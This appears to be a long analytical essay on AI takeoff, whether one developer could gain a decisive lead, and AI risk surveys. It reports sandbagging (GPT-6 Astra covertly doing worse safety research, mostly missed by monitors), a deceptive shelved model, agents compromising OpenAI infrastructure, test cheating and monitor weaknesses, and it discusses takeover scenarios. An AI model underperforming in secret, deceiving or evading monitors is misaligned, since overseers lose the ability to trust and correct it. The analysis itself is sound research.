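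A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with the failures of agents working alone. It is possible only if tasks AI can't help with take up no more than 10% of researchers' time. Agents in the Kirgis study were worst at judging evidence and abandoning approaches that weren't working, which seem like a large part of a researcher's job. Ten is therefore too high unless these tasks take little time or AI helps people with them even though it can't do them alone. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, but METR has found such reports unreliable. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it criticised a staff survey partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

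The index behind METR's measurements consists largely of tasks with clear answers, and developers can train AI more easily on tasks that a computer can mark. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as how quickly a small language model trains. A company could raise its scores very quickly with many improvements of this sort, while its people supplied the occasional new method.

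Newer models may explain part of the difference. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, and by the autumn Anthropic's researchers had better models, including some unreleased ones. But METR's own conclusion agrees fairly well with the tests of agents working alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although staff described early signs that this might change.

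The failures at open-ended research fit gradual progress. As long as people have to choose the problems and check the results, they are a weak link in Jones's sense, and making more copies of the AI won't remove it. METR's doubling and the rise in OpenAI's success rates over seven months both fit acceleration. The doubling is also evidence against the most severe shortages of computing power for experiments. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs had equal weight, extra thinking could at most double the speed of software progress. With software responsible for half of earlier progress, total progress would then be at most 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's figure of 1.9 is above that limit, but METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is below it.

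An explosion requires the rate to keep rising, so even a true doubling would not amount to one. METR compared one year with an earlier period, which can't show whether the rise will continue.

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. The removed material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for later models.

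Readers can therefore see that Anthropic's scores rose faster, but they can't check METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause, or whether the acceleration is likely to continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic removed the details that others would need to judge this.

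Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Publishing everything might not reduce the disagreement. The redactions are relevant to Hanson's assumption that a project could not keep a powerful method secret for long. Anthropic evidently believes that it knows things its rivals don't and that they would benefit from learning them.

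### When owners noticed

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

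OpenAI tested its product, found a problem and gave up a planned release in a very competitive market, which is how Hanson expects owners to behave. However, such tests are much less useful against a model that behaves well only while it is weak. OpenAI also chose the tests itself and set the standard for passing them.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November, is less reassuring. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model before the shelved one, did worse work on some safety research than on comparable research of other kinds, and did not tell the people it was working for. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed this. Staff noticed odd behaviour, and a comparison of similar tasks then revealed the difference, but OpenAI could not find the exact cause.

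The owners eventually noticed because people became suspicious and designed a test. Poor work is hard to spot because it usually has an innocent explanation. It is especially worrying in safety research, because companies increasingly use AI to develop methods for testing and monitoring later AI. If that work is worse than it looks, owners may trust later tests too much. An earlier model had shown essentially no such difference, so a company can't assume that a problem absent from one model will be absent from the next.

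Owners have also noticed some of their AI agents' actions only afterwards. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences and extended its monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system that had monitored OpenAI's internal agents until then. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, though METR has not checked this.

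OpenAI's response to a later warning shows that restricting one model may do little to slow a company down. In August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI allowed staff to run it only in more secure settings. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the kinds of training OpenAI analysed. But researchers moved computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

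Hanson could say that an AI attempting a takeover would have to escape notice many times, while its owners need to catch it only once. This argument is strong if each occasion gives the owners a fresh chance. If a monitor catches one in five instances of some kind of misbehaviour, and its chances are independent, it has a 99.9% probability of catching at least one of 30 instances. But a monitor that can't recognise that kind of misbehaviour at all will miss all 30. The covert underperformance looks closer to the second case, at least for the automated monitors.

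Testers also have to work harder to understand their results. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The abilities METR measured depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. Owen and Bye found the misleading claims in their study because they checked each result, which takes time that a company in a hurry may not spend.

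An owner can notice a change and still tell the public less than it knows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

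The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

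Courts, governments and rivals can restrain a company only if they learn about the problems it finds in its AI systems. They hear mainly about problems that somebody caught, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. Even complete records would not show how well owners would detect a system able to take over the world, because none of the systems tested could do so.

These studies provide even less evidence about whether one developer could get far ahead of the others, since METR examined only Anthropic, and OpenAI reported on itself. But both companies describe agents doing a rapidly growing share of their research, which is more like the broad acceleration Hanson expects than a discovery that only one project has made.

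## How large a lead would be needed, and how large leads are

If all the leading developers speed up together, Hanson can say that none of them will get far enough ahead to take over the world. But Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that when progress is very fast, a lead of a few months could be worth as much as a lead of decades used to be. He later found a mistake in his argument, and correcting it changes which facts about AI companies matter most.

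### The argument from the Industrial Revolution

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Growth would be continuous, and many projects would share in it. Kokotajlo still thought there was a 30% or greater chance that one project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

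Kokotajlo compared the military strength of countries using Elo ratings, which measure the skill of chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world had been in 1910. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years.

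Thirty years' worth of progress takes three years if progress is 10 times as fast, and a little under four months if it is 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo thought leads of about a year were normal in technology, so an AI project might well have a long enough lead when takeoff began.

Hanson asks how one project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answers that it wouldn't have to. In his model, each project either publishes an idea it discovers, which lets everyone use it, or hoards it for its own use. Suppose the world has published 900 ideas, the leader has hoarded 100 and its nearest rival 50. The leader can use 1,000 ideas and the rival 950, even though others discovered most of the leader's 1,000. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, the gap will grow.

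He expected the leader to be able to keep its secrets for several years. AI might speed up research 100-fold, but leaks and spying would still depend on people and institutions much like today's. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and still took four more years to build its own. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept covering the losses.

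The claim about 30-year leads rests on a few examples, and Kokotajlo admitted that he was no historian. The claim may also have stopped being true when countries acquired nuclear weapons, since a country with the nuclear missiles of 1990 could destroy the cities of a country with the missiles of 2020. He also wrote that a six-month lead during takeoff would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, which is too high, because at 10 to 100 times the speed it would be like 5 to 50 years.

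### Ideas and clock time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. A lead in ideas is the number of discoveries that a project has and its rival lacks. A lead in clock time is how long the rival would need to catch up:

lead in clock time = lead in ideas / ideas the rival finds each year

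If the rival finds 100 ideas a year, a lead of 100 ideas is a lead of one year. If the rival speeds up tenfold, it can find 100 ideas in about five weeks, and if it speeds up a hundredfold, in less than four days. A project that starts takeoff a year ahead will therefore lose most of that lead unless it keeps finding ideas its rival lacks, even if nobody steals anything from it.

Kokotajlo compared two projects that share nothing with each other to two identical cars speeding up as they join a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

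He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He still thought a decisive advantage was possible, but his main argument now suggested that it was unlikely if many projects contributed to progress.

### How long secrets last

In both versions, Kokotajlo assumed that the lead a project needs gets shorter as progress speeds up. One reader asked whether the ability to win might depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo agreed that a model of this kind might be better. Speed by itself would then make no difference. Suppose a project is 100 ideas ahead but needs a lead of 3,000 ideas to win, which is 30 years' worth at 100 a year:

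| Ideas the rival finds each year | Lead the project has | Lead it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 year | 30 years |
| 1,000 | 5 weeks | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 4 days | 16 weeks |

However fast progress is, the project has one thirtieth of the lead it needs. Faster progress helps the project only if it keeps some of the new ideas secret.

Suppose takeoff produces 10,000 new ideas. If the leader hoards 10% of them and everyone else publishes, it ends up 1,100 ideas ahead, which is too few to win. If it hoards 30%, it ends up 3,100 ahead, which is enough. This fits Kokotajlo's guess that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

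However, rivals can hoard ideas too. If one rival hoards 20%, the leader that hoards 30% is only 1,100 ideas ahead. If two rivals each hoard 20% and share their secrets, they overtake the leader. In 2019 Kokotajlo doubted that rivals would manage to share AI research, because progress depended so much on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would in effect be one project and might itself gain a decisive advantage.

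The size of a hoard also depends on how long each secret lasts:

size of hoard = secret ideas found each year × years each one stays secret

A leader that finds 50 secret ideas a year and keeps each one for two years will stay about 100 ideas ahead. If its research speeds up a hundredfold and secrets still last two years, its lead grows to 10,000 ideas, far more than it needs. But if rivals also speed up a hundredfold and find the same ideas independently, each secret might last only a week, and the lead would stay at 100. So faster research helps the leader a great deal if rivals learn its secrets mainly through leaks and spies, which work at a human pace, but helps little if rivals with equally fast AI soon rediscover its ideas.

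A reader of the review suggested that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as technology does. Kokotajlo agreed and thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past, but he wasn't sure this would outweigh the effect he had overlooked.

Christiano conceded that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead of the others and then win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He still thought it implausible for anything as small as a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the US government, because it could gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks. He usually imagined that AIs had already taken over the company.

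### How quickly rivals find the same things

The two leading American companies seem to rediscover each other's results quickly. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s and an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. On 5 December they jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both were testing unreleased models at the time, so their private work also seems to be at a similar stage.

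Announcement dates don't show when each company first had a result, because a company could keep a proof for months and publish it on hearing that a rival was close. But neither company always comes first. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Anthropic followed with its own result in November. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, one of its mathematicians had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

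The leading companies' models also get similar test scores. On Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, OpenAI's best model on general release in April 2026 scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. The margins of error are larger than these differences. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain the 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a gap of 4 points represents roughly four months of progress.

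### How far behind other developers are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the best ones are mostly Chinese. How far they lag behind the best closed models therefore gives some idea of how fast AI methods spread and how far behind China is. Several groups have measured this lag as the time since closed models could first do what the best open models can do now.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its estimates over time. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used 70 short tasks and several longer tests, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four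 months earlier. In the simulated attack, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in five areas, including mathematics and software engineering. *How far behind are open models?* combines results from 17 benchmarks.

| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
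| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, models from 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 | Five areas | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 |

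The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because a model may have seen public questions in training. So a lag of six to ten months is more believable than a lag of three or four.

Other reports give the gap as a percentage of test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. A small percentage can correspond to a long delay, because a test on which all the best models score over 90% doesn't measure how much better one of them is at harder work. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, partly because of US export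 controls on chips.

Several of these lags are longer than 0.3 years, the shorter of the two leads that Kokotajlo thought might be decisive. But that figure applies only if progress is 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, and neither weapons nor the world economy is improving nearly that fast. A seven-month lead on AI tests is also a much smaller advantage than a seven-month lead in everything a country would need to win a war.

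Kokotajlo's correction implies that the lag should shrink as progress speeds up, unless the leaders' hoard grows. METR estimates that progress across all developers has been about 1.4 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the leaders' advantage in ability had stayed the same, a three-month lag should have fallen to about two months. On Epoch AI's figures, the lag rose to four months, which would mean the advantage had nearly doubled. Both estimates are rough, and AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk. It is unclear whether the leaders' hoard is growing, but the evidence doesn't show that everyone else is simply catching up.

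If one follower fails, others are likely to take its place. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading developers in the United States but dozens of strong ones in China.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

Most of these comparisons cover only released models. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its best public one, a rival seven months behind the public model is 13 months behind the internal one.

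In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* described an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were using heavily for coding, other agentic work and data generation. Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement, though a smaller one than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. By November, the lead of unreleased models over public ones appeared larger. Mills cites more than two dozen people who know about the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

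In 2019, Kokotajlo imagined that the leading AI companies would "go quiet" early in takeoff, using public research while hoarding their own. Keeping models internal for safety would have some of the same effect. Rivals can catch up by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic. A rival can't distill a model it has no access to. But both leading companies seem to have internal models, so secrecy may increase their lead over everyone else without putting either far ahead of the other.

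The best-known sign of a larger lead was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though it was unclear how much better it was at finding them. But that estimate measures its lead over the trend rather than over a rival. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and AISI says the two models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen.

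Weaker models may also be good enough for defence. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when unreleased OpenAI models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The incident shows that a lead in attacking ability doesn't leave everyone else helpless, though one incident can't settle the disagreement.

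### Who has the computing power

Companies can copy ideas, but they have to buy chips and build data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest data-centre companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

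A project's starting size affects how much it would have to outgrow the rest of the world. A project that starts with a tenth of the world's total would need to double its size relative to the rest of the world a little more than three times to match it, while one that starts with a ten-thousandth would need about 13 doublings.

So far, more computing power has given companies only a temporary lead. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 86 times as much computing power to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The two models have nearly the same score on Epoch AI's index. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot caught up in under seven months with a much smaller training run. Moonshot could benefit from half a year of new methods, and perhaps from other companies' models.

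Computing power may matter more when AI does most of the research, because a company's share of new discoveries might then depend on its share of the world's AI chips. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30% of the research would probably be decisive, and a company might need roughly 30% of the chips to do that much. Amazon accounts for about 30% of the four companies' planned spending, but it rents much of its capacity to others, including Anthropic. The chips are concentrated in a few companies, but no single AI developer controls most of them.

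A government could change this by merging several companies' projects or taking them over. The United States could put a very large share of the world's AI chips under one project, and no company could easily buy that many. This is one reason to take Christiano's distinction between companies and major powers seriously.

### Whether governments can stop a leader

For now, governments can interfere with AI companies quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as, in practice, a licensing system.

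If a company is forced to stop offering a model, its own researchers may still be able to use it to build the next one. The government's voluntary framework gives officials access to top models before release, so a company that never released its best model might avoid that review. Officials may still learn of dangerous abilities if companies choose to tell them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the weaknesses in cryptography.

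A government's power over one company also depends partly on having another to turn to. In early 2026, during a dispute over limits on military use, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The department could do without Anthropic because a rival had models that were nearly as good. If one company were years ahead, refusing its products might leave the government much worse off. So governments can check a leading company most easily when its lead is small and there is least need to check it.

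Governments may not want to slow the leader down, either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also notes that a commission set up to advise Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. A government that believes this might give the leading project more money, chips and protection from spies. That would help the project build up its hoard, which would also benefit an AI that secretly controlled the project.

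### Whether a state could gain a decisive advantage

Recent papers disagree about what a leading state could do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a view it calls the dominance doctrine. Supporters of this view think that once AI does AI research, the most capable system will improve fastest, so even a small lead will become impossible to close. They expect the leader to then develop weapons that can cheaply disable all its opponents, including their nuclear forces. This argument is like Kokotajlo's two cars without the wind, so it holds only if the leader keeps most of its progress secret.

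Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether being one step ahead would be enough to defeat opponents. If AI advances through many levels of capability, an AI at level 30 might easily defeat opponents whose AI is at level 15, but not those at level 29. They also expect catching up to be easier than pushing ahead, because more computing power and data bring diminishing returns and followers can distil the leader's models. They add that better algorithms might not have the same diminishing returns, in which case a large lead could still develop.

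Followers can also shorten a lead by force or theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the highest level can keep out the most determined and best-funded states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A state that stole a leader's model could close much of the gap at once, if it had the chips and skill to use it. A state could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres if it thought it was about to lose permanently.

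Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) accept that a small American lead might grow into a much larger one, but say it's not at all clear that even this would bring a decisive advantage. To gain one, the United States would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level. If an opponent had 1,000 warheads and the United States could destroy or intercept 99% of them, ten would still get through. Patell and Guest cite Coates, who concludes that a decisive advantage is unlikely for technical reasons of this kind.

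Other analysts worry that AI could find an opponent's submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence almost perfect. Rendall and colleagues counter with the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Hiding submarines better or building decoys might be much easier than finding every submarine at once. But nobody knows how a contest between AIs far more capable than today's would go, and a country with much weaker AI might not know which countermeasures it needed.

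Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. His evidence comes from a period when companies released most of their best models, so it is less informative about a period when they might keep their best models and the methods behind them secret.

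A lead could be dangerous even if it never became decisive. Patell and Guest warn that other countries might attack first if they believed the United States was about to gain the power to destroy them. They would not need to be certain. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could easily misjudge the other's strength. Such a war could kill a great many people without any AI taking over. Hanson's estimate of the risk from foom doesn't include this danger.

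These papers are mostly about whether a government could win, and the answer might be different for an AI. The threat of nuclear retaliation deters governments because they care about their cities and the people in them. An AI whose only goal was to count grains of sand might not care about either. But it would still need chips, electricity and, for a while, human workers, and a nuclear war could destroy all of these. So deterrence might work on such an AI until it had enough equipment in safe places to do without the rest of the economy.

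## What surveys and risk estimates depend on

Nobody can observe how often AIs take over the world, so any estimate of the total risk is a judgement. People on both sides cite surveys of these judgements. How much we can learn from a survey depends on what the researchers asked and whom they asked.

### Economists' forecasts of growth

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly political ones a year or two ahead. Half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and half on AI policy. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of invited experts finished it.

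Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and AI researchers do years of work in months or days. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow. Superforecasters gave it 13%. The question was which scenario would match the world best overall, so 14% is not the chance that everything in the rapid description comes true.

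The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. When economists assumed rapid AI progress, their median forecasts rose only to 3.3% and 3.5%. On the same assumption, superforecasters expected 4.0% in the late 2040s and AI experts expected 5.3%. The economists mostly explained their caution by slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because of how soon they expected it to arrive.

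These forecasts lend some support to the idea that growth will stay gradual, but they can't be used to estimate the risk of catastrophe. The questions covered AI progress, growth, jobs, inequality and policy, and existential risk came up only in some participants' written explanations.

Nobody can work out the risk from the growth figures either, because a small chance of disaster barely changes a median. Suppose an economist thinks rapid progress brings a 10% chance of human extinction. Her median growth forecast is then the 44th percentile of the growth she expects if people survive, which may be only slightly lower than the 50th. Two economists could therefore give nearly the same growth forecast and have very different views about whether AI will kill everyone.

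### Forecasters who disagree about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that survey with several universities, had asked about catastrophe earlier. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 and published in 2023, experts and superforecasters estimated various risks and tried to persuade one another, but neither group changed the other's estimates much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, whether or not it caused extinction, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

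Superforecasters in the tournament expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Both forecasts were too late, the superforecasters' by more, which is a reason to discount both groups' views on the speed of AI progress. The institute's next study showed that this is a weaker reason to discount their views on extinction.

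For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought 11 sceptics together with 11 worried participants for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. They debated online, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously.

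| Group | When asked | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics in the paired study | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried participants in the paired study | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
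| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The last three rows provide very little evidence of how common each view is. Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately chose participants who disagreed. The 2026 figure comes from 59 attendees of a small summit for leaders in the field. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* noted that such people are in the field partly because they are worried.

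The sceptics' 0.12% is also an estimate of existential catastrophe, which the paired study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and not of the chance that AI takes over. An AI that seized power and kept a billion people alive under its rule would not count. For the death of more than 60% of people within five years, the median sceptic gave 1%, about eight times the 0.12%, and the median worried participant gave 32%.

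The two groups' risk estimates were much closer for the next thousand years. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and worried participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The median sceptic expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried participant expected this in 2045. The typical sceptic therefore partly agrees with Hanson, who expects AIs to end up running most of civilisation.

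### What explained the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the sceptical and worried participants closer together. They and the participants came up with about 250 questions and tested the most promising. The best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a laboratory. The median sceptic put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 1%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe would rise to 1%.

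Even an answer to this question would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. Most of that would come from worried participants becoming slightly less worried if the evidence did not appear, because both sides thought it probably wouldn't.

The question closest to foom was whether the computing power needed to match the best AI results in a major field would fall 100-fold within a single month. Worried participants gave this about a 15% chance and sceptics 2%. If it happened, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 0.3%. The question is about how fast AI improves, and its answer would be the same whether one company or ten made the discovery.

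Progress in mathematics would have changed the sceptics' minds even less. They gave a 20% chance that AI would meet the study's test for solving new mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic's risk estimate was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. Their mistake about the Olympiad therefore has little bearing on their risk estimates. Neither group's median risk estimate would have changed if US growth averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Participants disagreed about what explosive growth would mean for the risk. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would think catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely because people had kept powerful AI under control, and four would not change their estimate.

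Most of the written disagreement concerned four things:

- how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant way
- how often AIs would develop goals that led them to kill everyone
- whether killing everyone would remain very hard
- how well society would respond to the danger

Speed and goals were therefore among the main reasons for the gap, but the concentration of capability in one project was not. A worried participant mentioned that concentration while listing the sceptics' best arguments. She wrote that if AI improved smoothly, even a superintelligent AI might fail to break into military computers, because many other AIs nearly as capable would have an interest in stopping it. This is Hanson's argument, but the study gives no sign that it was the reason most of the sceptics were sceptical.

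One sceptic put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some of the other sceptics would call that high. Changing that figure to 60% and keeping the sceptic's other assumptions would quadruple the estimated risk. The sceptics' estimates, like Hanson's, therefore depend partly on their expectations about AI motives.

### Multiplying Hanson's assumptions

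Hanson reached "much less than one percent" by listing things that would all have to happen. Treated as six assumptions, his list gives a very low figure even if none of them is especially unlikely. If each has a 40% chance and they are independent, the chance of all six is

0.4⁶ ≈ 0.4%

If each has an 80% chance, the result is

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

The combined probability reaches 1% when each of the six assumptions has a 46% chance. Hanson gave no separate figures, so a reader can't tell how close his total was to 1%. A critic who thinks each assumption is twice as likely as Hanson does, which seems a modest disagreement, will get 64 times the risk.

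Independence means that learning that one assumption is true should not change one's estimate of the others. If it does, the correct calculation is

P(all six) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

To see how much this matters, suppose self-improvement is equally likely to turn out easy or hard. If it's easy, each assumption has a 70% chance, and if it's hard, each has a 10% chance. Each still has a 40% chance overall. But the chance of all six is now

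0.5 × 0.7⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 5.9%

This is 14 times the figure for independent assumptions, even though the probability of each assumption is the same in both cases. The assumptions tend to be true together because they have a common cause.

Some of Hanson's assumptions probably go together in this way. If an AI improved very quickly, its owners would have less time to notice that its goals had changed. If a company kept its method secret, fewer outsiders could spot the problem. Other assumptions may make each other less likely. A large gain, for example, might require enormous data centres, which would be hard to hide. Links between assumptions can therefore raise or lower the total, and which effect is larger depends on the particular assumptions.

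The estimate also depends on the number of assumptions. Newer arguments for doom don't need a radical change of goals, and removing that assumption leaves five, which multiply to 1.0% at 40% each. Removing the change from tool to agent as well raises the result to 2.6%.

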